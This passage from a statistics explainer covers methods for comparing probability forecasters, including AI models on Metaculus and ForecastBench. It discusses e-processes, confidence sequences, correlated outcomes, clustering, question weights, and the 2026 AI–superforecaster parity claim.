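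The analyst can therefore check after every question and reject the null hypothesis whenever the capital reaches 20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process, and its value at any moment is an e-value. One divided by the highest value so far is a p-value that stays valid however often the analyst looks. For the ten questions, this p-value is 1/1.43, or .70, compared with .08 from a one-sided t-test. To test for an advantage on either side, the analyst runs a second bet with the factor 1 + .5d and rejects the null hypothesis when the capital from either bet reaches 40.

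Henzi and Ziegel also quote a verbal scale, on which an e-value of 1.35 is poor evidence because it falls between 1 and 3.16. Values from 10 to 31.6 are strong evidence, and values above 100 are decisive.

The stake of .5 is arbitrary, and Henzi and Ziegel show how to choose a better one. Let m be the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the event's true probability is m, the two forecasts have the same expected Brier score. The bettor picks a probability η on A's side of m, then multiplies the capital by η/m if the event happens and by (1 − η)/(1 − m) if it does not. On question 1 the forecasts were 80% and 60%, so m is .7. A bettor who fully trusts A sets η at .8 and multiplies the capital by 1.14 if the event happens or .67 if it does not. Fully trusting A on all ten questions gives a final capital of 1.91. Setting η three quarters of the way from B's forecast to A's, as Henzi and Ziegel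 did in their weather examples, gives 1.42. Any η on A's side of m is valid if the bettor chooses it before the outcome is known.

The bettor can also skip questions, as long as the decision to skip uses only what was known at the time of the forecast. Henzi and Ziegel, for example, tested warnings of heavy rain by betting only on days when a forecast probability was at least 50%.

Betting only on questions that have resolved early breaks this rule, because whether a question resolves early depends on its outcome. If A is the 50% forecaster in Metaculus's example and B is the correct one, each early resolution has a d of −.39 and multiplies the capital by 1.195, so 17 of them take it past 20. There is about a four in five chance that at least 17 of the 100 questions will resolve Yes, and the e-process will then lead to the conclusion, before the decade is over, that the worse forecaster is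 the better one.

### Why the questions need not be independent or alike

The betting argument requires only an expected value for the next question, given the past, so the questions need not be independent or equally hard. A more conventional test of score differences uses the same idea.

Just before question i resolves, dᵢ has an expected value, mᵢ, given both forecasts and everything that has happened so far. The surprise, dᵢ − mᵢ, therefore has an expected value of zero, whatever happened earlier. The running total of these surprises is a martingale, which means that its expected next value is always its current value.

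Surprises on different questions are uncorrelated. Once the surprise on question 1 is known, the expected surprise on question 2 is still zero, so the expected product of the two is also zero. The variance of the total surprise is therefore the sum of the separate variances, as it would be with independent questions. This holds even if the questions become harder, one outcome changes the probability of the next, or the forecasters learn from their mistakes.

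This method estimates the average of the mᵢ, which is A's average expected disadvantage over the questions actually asked. The Diebold–Mariano test instead estimates a stable long-run mean, so it has to treat slow swings in the forecasters' relative accuracy as noise.

*Evaluating probability forecasts* proves that the total surprise is approximately normal when there are many questions, and uses this to turn the martingale argument into a confidence interval. Because the true probabilities are unknown, the interval uses the largest possible variance, as did the earlier interval of −.18 to +.05 for the ten questions.

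The paper applies the method to rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. Forecasts made one day ahead had a Brier score of .125. Forecasting two days ahead raised the score by .021, with a margin of error of .010. Each further day, up to the seventh, raised it by .007 to .020. Four of the six increases were significant even with the cautious variance.

Analysts can narrow the interval if they can group events with equal probabilities, as banks do with loans of similar risk. They can then estimate the variance of the outcomes from the frequency of events in each group. In three simulated comparisons with 300 forecasts each, the average estimate of the standard deviation was within 2% of the true value, and at least half of the individual estimates were between about 5% below and 7% above it. However, few AI questions come in such groups.

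This interval needs a large sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. It accounts for dependence on the past but not for repeated checking, so recalculating it after each question resolves causes the same problem as with the t-test.

### Better at some time, or better on average

Henzi and Ziegel's e-process stays valid under repeated checking and does not need a large sample, but rejecting its null hypothesis may not show that forecaster A is better than forecaster B overall. The null is that A is never better than B, so it is false if A was better in even one period. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* gives an example in which A is slightly better than B every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A bettor who noticed the pattern could make a large profit by betting only on Sundays. The e-value would then be huge, even though B is the better choice overall.

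The difference also appears in real forecasts. Henzi and Ziegel compared statistical methods for correcting rain forecasts at four European airports, with about five years of test data. For one pair of methods at Brussels, the mean Brier scores were .117 and .118. A Diebold–Mariano test gave p = .07, while the e-value was about 130, because the bet's gains from a small advantage built up over the years. For another pair at Frankfurt, the e-value was about 160 billion. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* reanalysed the Frankfurt forecasts and did not find enough evidence that the same method was better on average.

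The paper tests the more useful null hypothesis that A is no better than B on average, up to any point in the record. Its e-process for the Brier score is

exp[−λ Σdᵢ − ψ(λ) Σ(dᵢ − d̄ᵢ₋₁)²],

where λ is a stake between 0 and ½, d̄ᵢ₋₁ is the average difference on the earlier questions (zero at the start), and ψ(λ) = [−ln(1 − 2λ) − 2λ]/4. The first term adds up the score differences, so a bad spell for A cancels a good one. The second is a penalty for variability, which keeps the bettor from expecting a gain under the null hypothesis. With λ = .4 the process ends at 1.24 on the ten questions. In practice the paper averages over many values of λ instead of choosing one.

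The bet with the factor 1 − .5d is also valid for this hypothesis because its stake is fixed. If the average expected d is at least zero, the expected factors average at most 1, and positive numbers that average at most 1 have a product of at most 1. This guarantee doesn't hold if the stake varies, because betting more during periods when A does well can produce a gain even if A is worse overall.

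*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* also provides a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one computed after each question. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true average difference. For an ordinary 95% interval, that probability applies at only one sample size. In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes whose probabilities jumped at several points, the ordinary interval missed the true value at some time in far more than 5% of runs. The confidence sequences never missed it, which suggests that they were wider than necessary.

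The paper's largest example covers 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. In the final interval, FiveThirtyEight's mean Brier score was .0006 to .0027 higher than that of the Las Vegas betting odds. The e-value for the odds being better on average was 2,979, above the required 40. But the confidence sequence settled in favor of the odds only after about 10,000 games.

| Method | What the analyst can conclude | Main assumptions | Valid under repeated checks? |
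|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating probability forecasts* | A is better on average | Many questions, their number fixed in advance | No |
| Henzi and Ziegel | A is better at some time | Stakes chosen before the outcomes | Yes |
| *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* | A is better on average up to some time | Scores with known limits | Yes |

### The price of looking at any time

Protection against every possible stopping time reduces power. The bet with factor 1 − .5d would need about 100 questions to reach 20 if it kept growing at its average rate on the ten questions. The bolder bet, which treats A's forecasts as correct, would need about 46. If A's true advantage is the observed .065, a one-sided t-test with a sample size fixed in advance needs about 27 questions for 80% power.

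An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, while a formula in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* implies that the confidence sequence extends at least 3.03. Matching the ordinary interval's width therefore takes about 2.4 times as many questions. The sequence is this narrow only near one sample size, which the analyst has to choose in advance, and it is relatively wider at all others. For the ten questions, with the same cautious variance as before, the interval would run from −.24 to +.11 instead of −.18 to +.05.

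This tradeoff is worthwhile when data arrive steadily and an early answer has value, for example when a company is deciding which of two forecasting systems to keep running. An analyst who can commit to a single test date learns more from the same questions by using an ordinary test. Metaculus did this with its bots. In September 2024 it published provisional standings in which two bots were ahead of the professional forecasters, but it waited until all the questions had resolved in October to make its main comparison, between a team of the best bots and the professionals.

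### Many long questions open at once

So far we have assumed that each question resolves before the forecasters answer the next. If they answer many questions in January and all of them resolve in December, one unexpected event during the year can affect every outcome. The surprises, measured relative to what was known in January, are then correlated, and the martingale argument fails.

The failure can be severe. Suppose 32 questions all depend on whether one laboratory releases a model this year, which has a 50% chance of happening. A says 60% on every question and B says 40%, so they are equally accurate. If the laboratory releases the model, d is −.2 on every question, and the bet multiplies the capital by 1.1 each time, bringing it to 21. The analyst would therefore reject a true null hypothesis half the time.

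Henzi and Ziegel handle forecasts that overlap in a regular pattern by splitting them into series that do not overlap. Suppose forecasters answer a question every month about an event three months away. The January, April and July forecasts form one series of bets, those from February, May and August a second, and those from March, June and September a third. The average of the capital from the three series is a valid e-value. Stopping is harder, because the bettor has already staked capital on forecasts that are still open. Henzi and Ziegel stop only when the capital would remain above the threshold even if every open bet lost.

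Splitting greatly reduces power. For one comparison of four-day rain forecasts at Frankfurt, the Diebold–Mariano p-value was .00006, while the e-value was only 5.5. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* offers a related method for its average-based hypothesis, but that method is also conservative. If twelve interleaved series all gave the same p-value, the combined p-value would be almost seven times as large. The paper leaves open how to construct a narrow confidence sequence for overlapping forecasts.

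Another option is to measure each surprise from the day before the question resolves, when the earlier outcomes are known. *Evaluating probability forecasts* in effect does this for rain, even when the forecast was a week old. However, the answer to a long-running question about AI is often almost certain by the last day. The "expected" score difference then already includes most of the year's luck, so a significant result is weak evidence of who forecast better in January. The method also fails if one event settles several questions on the same day.

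When questions open together, the safe approach is to treat the whole batch as one round and multiply the capital by a single factor based on the mean difference. The test then remains valid however strongly the outcomes are correlated, but the capital grows very slowly. If the ten invented questions were one batch, the factor 1 − .5d would be only 1.03. Even the largest stake that could never make the capital negative, about 4.65 for these forecasts, would give a factor of 1.30, and reaching a capital of 20 would take 12 equally good batches. With one batch a year, an analyst would do better to fix a test date and use a test that allows for correlation between the questions.

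## Questions whose outcomes are correlated

A single event can settle many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) counts 509 questions in ForecastBench about whether a particular share will close higher on a later date. A general rise in the stock market would resolve most of them Yes. A test that treats such questions as independent counts the same luck many times. The size of the resulting distortion depends on the forecasts as well as the outcomes.

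### The covariance of two score differences

For forecasts a and b and an outcome x, the score difference is again d = (a − b)(a + b − 2x), which changes by −2(a − b) when x goes from 0 to 1. For two questions, therefore,

Cov(d₁, d₂) = 4(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) Cov(x₁, x₂).

If the two questions are the same, the covariance becomes the variance of a single difference, 4(a − b)²π(1 − π), where π is the true probability. *Evaluating probability forecasts* uses a martingale argument that leaves only these variances, but the covariances reappear when many questions are open at the same time.

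Correlated outcomes do the most harm when one forecaster is consistently higher than the other. Suppose A says 60% and B says 40% on each of 30 questions, and 22 resolve Yes. Then d is −.2 for each Yes and +.2 for each No, so its mean is −.093. If the true probabilities are 50%, the two forecasters are equally accurate and d has a standard deviation of .2. If the questions are also independent, the standard error of the mean is .2/√30, or .037, which gives z = −2.56 and a p-value of about .01.

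Now suppose that every pair of outcomes has a correlation of .3. All the gaps a − b are +.2, so every pair of differences also has a correlation of .3. The variance of the mean is then 9.7 times as large, z becomes −.82 and the p-value rises to about .41.

If A had instead said 60% on half the questions and 40% on the other half, and B had done the reverse, the same correlation would have made the test more precise. An unexpected run of Yes outcomes would help A on half the questions and hurt A on the rest, so the variance of the score difference would be .7 times what it is for independent questions. The ten invented questions are close to this case. A is above B on six and below on four, and the gaps add up to only −.1. If one factor moved all ten outcomes the same way, much of its effect on the total score difference would cancel.

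The wording of a question makes no difference. Changing "Will the record fall?" to "Will the record stand?" reverses the outcome, but it also reverses the sign of a − b, so the product stays the same. The effect of correlated outcomes depends on whether A repeatedly favours the same state of the world, such as fast AI progress, more than B does.

### Effective sample size

For n differences with equal variances and a correlation of r between every pair, the variance of the mean is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent questions. The effective sample size is therefore

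n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The 30 questions with r = .3 provide as much information as 3.1 independent ones. Adding more questions with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here.

Very small correlations matter in large sets. The earlier calculation for Metaculus's 64 AI questions used a hypothetical case in which they held only as much information as 32 independent ones. If the crowd leaned the same way on all of them, an average correlation of 1/63, or .016, would be enough to produce that case.

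Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a shared cause favors the wrong forecaster. A hidden fair coin determines whether the events in a set all have probability 2/3 or all have probability 1/3. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a third says 1/2, which is the correct probability for anyone who cannot see the coin. The third forecaster has the best expected score before the coin lands, but afterwards the forecaster whose number matches the events' probability has a better one.

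The original example uses the log score, and the Brier score gives the same ranking. If the coin favours the forecaster who says 2/3, that forecaster's Brier score beats that of the forecaster who says 1/2 by an average of .028 per question. Otherwise it is worse by an average of .083. The correlation between outcomes is only 1/9, but with 250 questions and a coin that favours the bolder forecaster, a test assuming independence would find that forecaster significantly better about 80% of the time. Across both coin results, an analyst would wrongly conclude that the bolder forecaster is better in about two trials out of five. Adding questions does not solve the problem, because any number of them would provide no more information than nine independent questions.

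Paleka and colleagues suggest the 2024 US presidential election as a real example to replace the coin. Many questions about 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended on who won. A system that assumed in September 2024 that a particular candidate would win had a good chance of topping a benchmark. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that any one election affects only one period.

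### Treating a cluster as one observation

If questions fall into independent clusters, the analyst can treat each cluster as a single observation. Suppose that in the ten-question set, questions 1–3 share a cause, as do 4–5, 6–7 and 8–10. The sums of d for the four clusters are −.36, +.04, −.08 and −.25.

The sign-flip test now flips all the differences in a cluster together. Four clusters allow 16 combinations of signs, and four of these give a total at least as far from zero as the observed −.65. The p-value is 4/16, or .25, compared with .17 when each question's difference was flipped separately. If A had won every cluster, the p-value would still have been 2/16, or .125. As with single questions, a two-sided p-value below .05 requires at least six clusters.

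Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired differences, which adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ over clusters (Σ within cluster (d − d̄))² ].

The clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one when deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, and close to it when they are unrelated. For three language-model tests, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.10 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so the 2,500 answers held about as much information as 700 independent ones.

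The formula is unreliable with only four clusters. For the ten questions, it gives a standard error of .025, well below the ordinary .043, because the deviations within clusters happen to cancel. The normal approximation then gives a p-value of .009. Using a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of clusters, raises the p-value to .08.

The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters with replacement and recalculates the mean of d. *evalci* (2026) describes a software package that does this for language-model tests, where a cluster can be a group of questions about one passage or several answers to the same question. For the ten questions, the middle 95% of the bootstrap means runs from −.105 to −.01, which excludes zero, but this interval is far too narrow. Only one of the four clusters favoured B, so a draw has a positive mean only if it contains that cluster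 four times, or three times along with the third cluster. Only 5 of the 256 possible draws do. Of these three methods, only the sign-flip test makes it obvious that four clusters are too few.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied this problem by simulating language-model tests with 3 to 100 questions. With few questions, intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. The only method that worked at every sample size was a Bayesian one. It starts from a range of plausible accuracies and degrees of clustering, and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The comparison favoured this method because the simulated data came from the same distributions it started from. When the distributions didn't match, its intervals still generally did at least as well as those based on the normal approximation.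 The method is designed for right or wrong answers, so score differences would need a different model.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests a method for making related forecasts agree, for instance by bringing the sum of the probabilities of an event and its negation closer to one. To get p-values, it draws 10,000 bootstrap samples of 243 market questions and 1,344 questions from data sets, keeping related questions together, and recentres the differences in Brier score. Keeping related questions together accounts for dependence within each group, but not for dependence between groups when one event affects many of them.

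*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) has only nine clusters, or question families, each including translations and repeats of the same questions. With nine families of equal size, a bootstrap interval would typically be about 20% narrower than a t interval based on the family averages. An exact sign-flip test would be a useful check, because nine families allow p-values as low as .004.

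Clustering sometimes makes little difference. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals from four language models in 200 groups, each with six pairs of proposals on the same literature. Resampling groups instead of pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27%, and the ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples. That widening implies a correlation within groups of only about .05 to .12. With 60 pairs in each group, the same correlations would have made the intervals from resampling groups roughly two to three times as wide as those from resampling pairs.

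All these methods assume that the analyst has defined the clusters correctly. Broader clusters are safer but leave fewer observations, and the analyst should choose the clusters before seeing the scores. The overall pace of AI progress may make outcomes correlated across all clusters, in which case none of these methods is enough.

### Simulating a shared factor

When one factor affects every question, the analyst can include it in a Monte Carlo test. In the 30-question example, the analyst simulates each data set by drawing a common probability from a distribution centred on 50%, then drawing all 30 outcomes with that probability. The analyst then counts how many simulated data sets are at least as lopsided as the real one, with 22 or more outcomes the same.

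Bowyer and colleagues drew the common probability for each cluster from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1. If its two parameters sum to c, the correlation between outcomes is 1/(1 + c). The table shows how the p-value for the 30 questions changes with the correlation.

| Outcome correlation | Effective sample size | z | p, normal | p, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
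| 0 | 30 | −2.56 | .01 | .02 |
| .05 | 12.2 | −1.63 | .10 | .13 |
| .1 | 7.7 | −1.29 | .20 | .25 |
| .2 | 4.4 | −.98 | .33 | .42 |
| .3 | 3.1 | −.82 | .41 | .55 |

By the normal approximation, a correlation of .024 is enough to raise the p-value above .05. The simulated p-values are higher because a strong shared factor makes lopsided results common. At a correlation of one third, the questions' shared probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so every count of Yes outcomes from 0 to 30 is equally likely.

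Most real questions have different probabilities. The analyst can then give each question a hidden normal variable,

√λ Z + √(1 − λ) e,

where Z is one random draw shared by all the questions and e is a separate draw for each. An event with a 30% chance happens if its hidden variable falls in the lowest 30% of the normal distribution. Every event keeps its own probability, while Z moves all of them together. For two events that each have a 50% chance, λ = .45 gives an outcome correlation of about .3. (An event that the factor makes less likely gets a minus sign in front of Z.) Bowyer and colleagues linked the results of two models on the same question with a similar pair of normal variables.

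Assuming that outcomes are correlated can strengthen the evidence instead of weakening it. In the earlier test of whether B's probabilities were true for the ten questions, z was −1.73 and the normal p-value was .083. A correlation of .3 between all ten outcomes would change z to −2.06 and the p-value to .04, because A's and B's disagreements nearly cancel. An analyst should not claim significance based on an unmeasured correlation. It is better to report the p-value for a range of plausible correlations, including zero, and rely on the highest.

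### Question weights

Metaculus proposed a simpler method for its 2024 bot tournament, which gives correlated questions less weight. An independent question has a weight of 1. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question has a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Three such questions have a weight of .5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions. The largest group in the tournament had six questions and counted as 2.4 questions. When a question appears again at a later date, the second version has a weight of ½, the third ⅓, and so on. For questions that are similar but not logically related, such as the approval ratings of two presidential candidates, Metaculus used its judgment. About 40% of the questions had a weight of 1, and the rest were between .4 and .6.

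The weights affect both the average score and its uncertainty. The weighted t-test and the weighted bootstrap both use the total weight as the effective sample size. In the t-test, the standard error is the weighted standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the total weight, and the degrees of freedom are the total weight minus one. The bootstrap draws a number of questions equal to the total weight, with probabilities proportional to the questions' weights.

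Metaculus found the t-test more cautious than the bootstrap, although it had expected the reverse. For one bot's average score against the professional forecasters, the 95% interval was −14 to 28 from the t-test and −8 to 20 from the bootstrap. For another bot, with a total weight of only five, the interval was −115 to 130 from the t-test and −4 to 10 from the bootstrap. Metaculus chose the t-test as its standard method.

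The first of these gaps is surprisingly large. With a total weight of 30, the t-test's small-sample correction and heavier tails would widen its interval by only about 6%, but the reported interval is 50% wider. Outliers or a difference in the calculations may explain the rest of the gap, so the comparison is not good evidence that one method is generally safer.

The covariance formula can be used to check the weights. Suppose each of the group's N questions asks whether a number will exceed a different threshold, and the number is equally likely to fall into any of the N + 1 intervals the thresholds create. If A is above B by the same amount on every question, the group's effective sample size is 2N/(N + 1).

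| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .53 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 3 | .50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | .40 | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| 15 | .25 | 3.75 | 1.88 |

The total weight is exactly right for groups of three questions, too low for groups of two, and too high for larger groups. As the number of thresholds increases, the total weight keeps growing, but the effective sample size stays below two.

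The right discount also depends on which forecasters the analyst is comparing, so a single weight per question can't be right for every pair. If A expects a higher number than B, A's probability is higher at every threshold, and the table applies. If they agree about the middle of the range but B is less certain, A's probability is higher than B's at the low thresholds and lower at the high ones. With three thresholds and gaps of +.1, 0 and −.1, the variance is a third lower than if the questions were independent.

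The direction of the correlation matters too. Metaculus gives the example of 64 questions, each on whether a particular team will win a basketball championship, and assigns them a total weight of about six. But only one team can win, so the outcomes are negatively correlated. If the teams were evenly matched and each forecaster's probabilities added up to one, the total score difference would have almost exactly the same variance as for 64 independent questions with those probabilities. The main problem with such a group is that the winning team's question can dominate the score, and weighting does not fix this.

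Metaculus acknowledges that the weights are subjective and do not capture the full covariance between questions. But anyone can see and recalculate them, and they are usually better than treating related questions as independent. They also stop a small group of questions from dominating a ranking. For example, one bot that had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms rose from 13th to 6th when those three counted as 1.5 questions. From the following tournament on, Metaculus planned to set the weights when it launched the questions, which would prevent anyone from choosing weights to produce a preferred result.

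In its later comparisons between bots and professionals, in its reports on the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, Metaculus gave every question a weight of 1, so the published p-values treat the questions as independent. It still gave lower weights to some of the questions that only bots answered. For spring 2026, Metaculus also ranked the bots on the bot-only questions without any weights, and the top ten were the same except that the eighth and tenth changed places.

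In the spring report, Metaculus ran eight language models, each in a standard version and a version with more reasoning. The version with more reasoning scored better for all eight models (one-sided sign test, p = .004). Metaculus warns that these results aren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. An analyst could avoid this problem by averaging the eight score differences on each question and then testing across questions.

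### Estimating correlations when each question resolves once

Two questions that each resolve once give one pair of outcomes, which is not enough to estimate their correlation. More questions from the same period don't necessarily help. In the 30-question example, 22 Yes outcomes could mean that the events were independent with probabilities of about 73%, or that they had probabilities of 50% and a shared factor happened to favour Yes. We cannot distinguish these explanations from the outcomes alone, because any shared factor took only one value.

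When two events are logically related, their covariance can sometimes be calculated from their probabilities instead of estimated. A number above 2 is also above 1, so the probability that it exceeds both is the probability that it exceeds 2. With probabilities of 60% for exceeding 1 and 30% for exceeding 2, the covariance is .3 − .6 × .3 = .12, and the correlation is .53. For two events that can't both happen, the covariance is minus the product of their probabilities.

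For other questions, forecasters can state how each probability depends on a shared event. Paleka and colleagues describe a good forecaster as working this way, estimating the probability of each outcome under either election result and then averaging the two. The same conditional forecasts give a covariance. Suppose a major model release has a 50% chance of happening this year. One event has a 70% chance with the release and 50% without it, and another has a 60% chance with it and 30% without it. If the release is the only connection between them, their covariance is

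.5 × .5 × (.7 − .5) × (.6 − .3) = .015,

and their correlation is about .06. That seems negligible, but 100 questions with this correlation are worth only about 14 independent ones when A is consistently above B. The estimate relies on someone's judgment, which the analyst should collect before the questions resolve and from someone other than the forecasters under test.

Earlier sets of similar questions provide more objective evidence. Across sets of 30 independent questions with probabilities of 50%, the number of Yes outcomes has a standard deviation of 2.7. With a correlation of .3, it is 8.5. Comparing the actual variation with these values gives an estimate of the average correlation, but a rough one if there are only a few sets. Within a single set, averaging the products of the deviations for pairs of questions in the same cluster gives a similar estimate. The ten invented questions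 have only eight such pairs, so their estimated correlation of −.39 is mostly noise.

Market prices can help estimate the covariance of two outcomes before either question resolves. If the two prices reflect all available information, nobody can predict their changes, and the covariance of the outcomes equals the expected sum of the products of the prices' daily changes, including the final jumps to 0 or 1. A year of prices gives hundreds of these products, instead of one pair of outcomes. The estimate will be too low if the year includes no event of the kind that would move both markets.

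When none of these estimates is convincing, an analyst can calculate the correlation at which a result would stop being significant. For a difference of t standard errors with n questions, this is approximately

[(t/1.96)² − 1] / (n − 1).

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by 4.6 standard errors on 93 questions. An average correlation of about .05 between the score differences would have made that lead statistically insignificant. An average that high is unlikely because the questions covered many unrelated subjects. It would be much more plausible for 93 questions about AI progress, particularly if one side consistently expected faster progress than the other.

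## Comparing many forecasters on different questions

The paired tests require two forecasters who answered the same questions, and forecasters on public leaderboards often haven't. New language models appear every few weeks and answer whatever questions are open at the time, while the people in the human benchmark may have answered a different set two years earlier. A leaderboard with hundreds of entries can also lead to hundreds of tests, some of which will look significant by chance.

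### Raw scores on different questions

A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is .25 for coin tosses and .0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but gives only the base rate on the coin tosses, and averages .125. Another gives only the base rate on the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from .25 to .15, and averages about .10. The second forecaster has the better average because predicting the rare events perfectly lowers the expected score by only .0475 per question.

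If the two forecasters answer different questions, comparing their scores can be meaningless. Someone who knows only the base rate and answers only the rare questions, always with 5%, has an expected score of .0475, while the skilled forecaster who answers only the coin tosses gets a worse score of .15.

The same thing can happen in the ten-question set. Suppose A had answered only questions 6–10 and B only questions 1–5. A would have averaged .228 and B .126, so B would look far better, but only because the last five questions were harder. A had the better average on both halves, with .062 against B's .126 on the first five questions and .228 against .294 on the last five.

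### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives language models 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates about time series such as share prices or counts of riots. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute originally ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that these scores were no longer comparable once forecasters had answered different sets of questions, so the institute now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty.

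For dataset questions the estimate comes from a two-way fixed-effects model, in which forecaster i's score on question j is

αᵢ + γⱼ + error.

Here γⱼ is the question's difficulty and αᵢ is the forecaster's accuracy, where a lower αᵢ is better. Forecasters who took part in several rounds link the questions in one round to those in another. In the example above, suppose a third forecaster, C, answered all ten questions and averaged .15 on the first five and .32 on the last five. A beat C by .092 on the last five, and B beat C by .024 on the first five. The model therefore puts A ahead of B by .068, close to the .065 from comparing them directly on all ten questions.

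This works because the last five questions were harder by almost the same amount for all three forecasters, as the model assumes. If C had forecast 50% on every question, and so scored .25 on each, the model would have treated the two halves as equally hard and put B ahead by .102. Weak forecasters can therefore be a poor link between strong ones. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with superforecasters depended entirely on such links, because GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and the superforecasters had answered their questions in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that limited overlap makes the ranking less certain.

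For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. If the price was 70%, the forecast was 80% and the event happened, the adjusted score is .04 − .09 = −.05. This score is the difference d with the market as forecaster B, and it can be calculated without linking models. The overall score is the mean of the market and dataset averages, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much in total as their 521 dataset questions.

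The institute checked the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true accuracy it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis with public code, reports that the adjusted ranking had a rank correlation of .91 with the true one. The correlation was .64 for the plain Brier score, .78 for a skill score and .81 for Metaculus's peer score, which compares forecasters with others on the same question. But a rank correlation across a whole leaderboard mostly reflects how well a method separates strong forecasters from weak ones, so it can be high even if the order of the top few is unreliable.

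The market adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market does not depend on the kind of question. Dominus tested this by grouping 423,396 forecasts by market price. Forecasters did better relative to the market when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0 or 100%, with a gap of .035 between the extreme groups. A forecaster who got many uncertain questions would therefore look better. But among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, the gap was only .013. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted market score only from −.0173 to −.0179.

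The public leaderboard displays a further transformation, the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) defines it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always forecasting 50% scores 50% and perfect forecasts score 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim. On a single question, the index is equivalent to the linear score |p − x|, which rewards forecasters for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

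The index can also change when the forecasts don't, because the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions to the adjusted score before calculating the index. Dominus found that this average rose by 37% between April and August 2026, which lowered the superforecasters' market index from 80.3 to 75.6 even though their adjusted score was the same. An analyst should therefore test differences in the adjusted score.

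### The parity claim of July 2026

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of .081 on ForecastBench, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had .101. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the linear trend to project that language models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters, and obtained one-sided bootstrap p-values of .41 for a system from Cassi AI, .16 and .15 for two from xAI, and .14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute called a first for any model.

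The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that the statistical extrapolation from them becomes less reliable with time, and that the results could shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals also overlapped substantially, so the evidence was more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

As with the AIA Forecaster, high p-values alone are weak evidence of parity. If the alternative hypothesis was that superforecasters are better, a p-value of .14 means they were ahead by about 1.1 standard errors. If that were the true gap, a one-sided test at the .05 level would detect it only 29% of the time. The 90% interval would extend to a superforecaster lead of 2.7 standard errors. A smaller set of questions would usually give a higher p-value for the same gap, so counting non-rejection as parity makes parity easier to claim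 with less data.

Dominus's figures show how large the uncertainty is on market questions. Cassi's adjusted score was −.0220, with a 95% interval from −.0403 to −.0055, and the superforecasters' was −.0173, with an interval from −.0354 to −.0016. The two sets of questions do not overlap, so the scores cannot be paired by question, and the difference between them carries the uncertainty of both. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of about .012 for the difference. Cassi's lead is .005, with an interval from a lead of .029 to a deficit of .020, which would be as large as GPT-4.5's overall gap in October 2025.

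### What an equivalence test would need

An equivalence test requires evidence that a difference is too small to matter. The analyst first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The usual method runs two one-sided tests at the .05 level, one against each end of the margin. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

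For the ten invented questions, the 90% interval from the paired t-test runs from −.143 to +.013. An analyst could claim equivalence only with a margin above .143, which is almost as large as A's Brier score. The data do support the more limited claim that A is not worse than B by .02 or more (p = .04), which depends only on the upper end of the interval. This one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, suits the claim that an AI system has caught up with people, because that claim still holds if the system is better.

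Equivalence usually takes many questions. If the true difference is zero, each one-sided test must succeed 90% of the time for both to succeed at least 80% of the time. The margin must then equal 1.645 + 1.28, or 2.93, standard errors, so

n = (2.93 s / margin)²,

where s is again the standard deviation of d. With s = .135, a margin of .02 requires about 390 questions and a margin of .01 about 1,560. If one forecaster is really worse by .01, showing that the gap is under .02 takes about 1,130.

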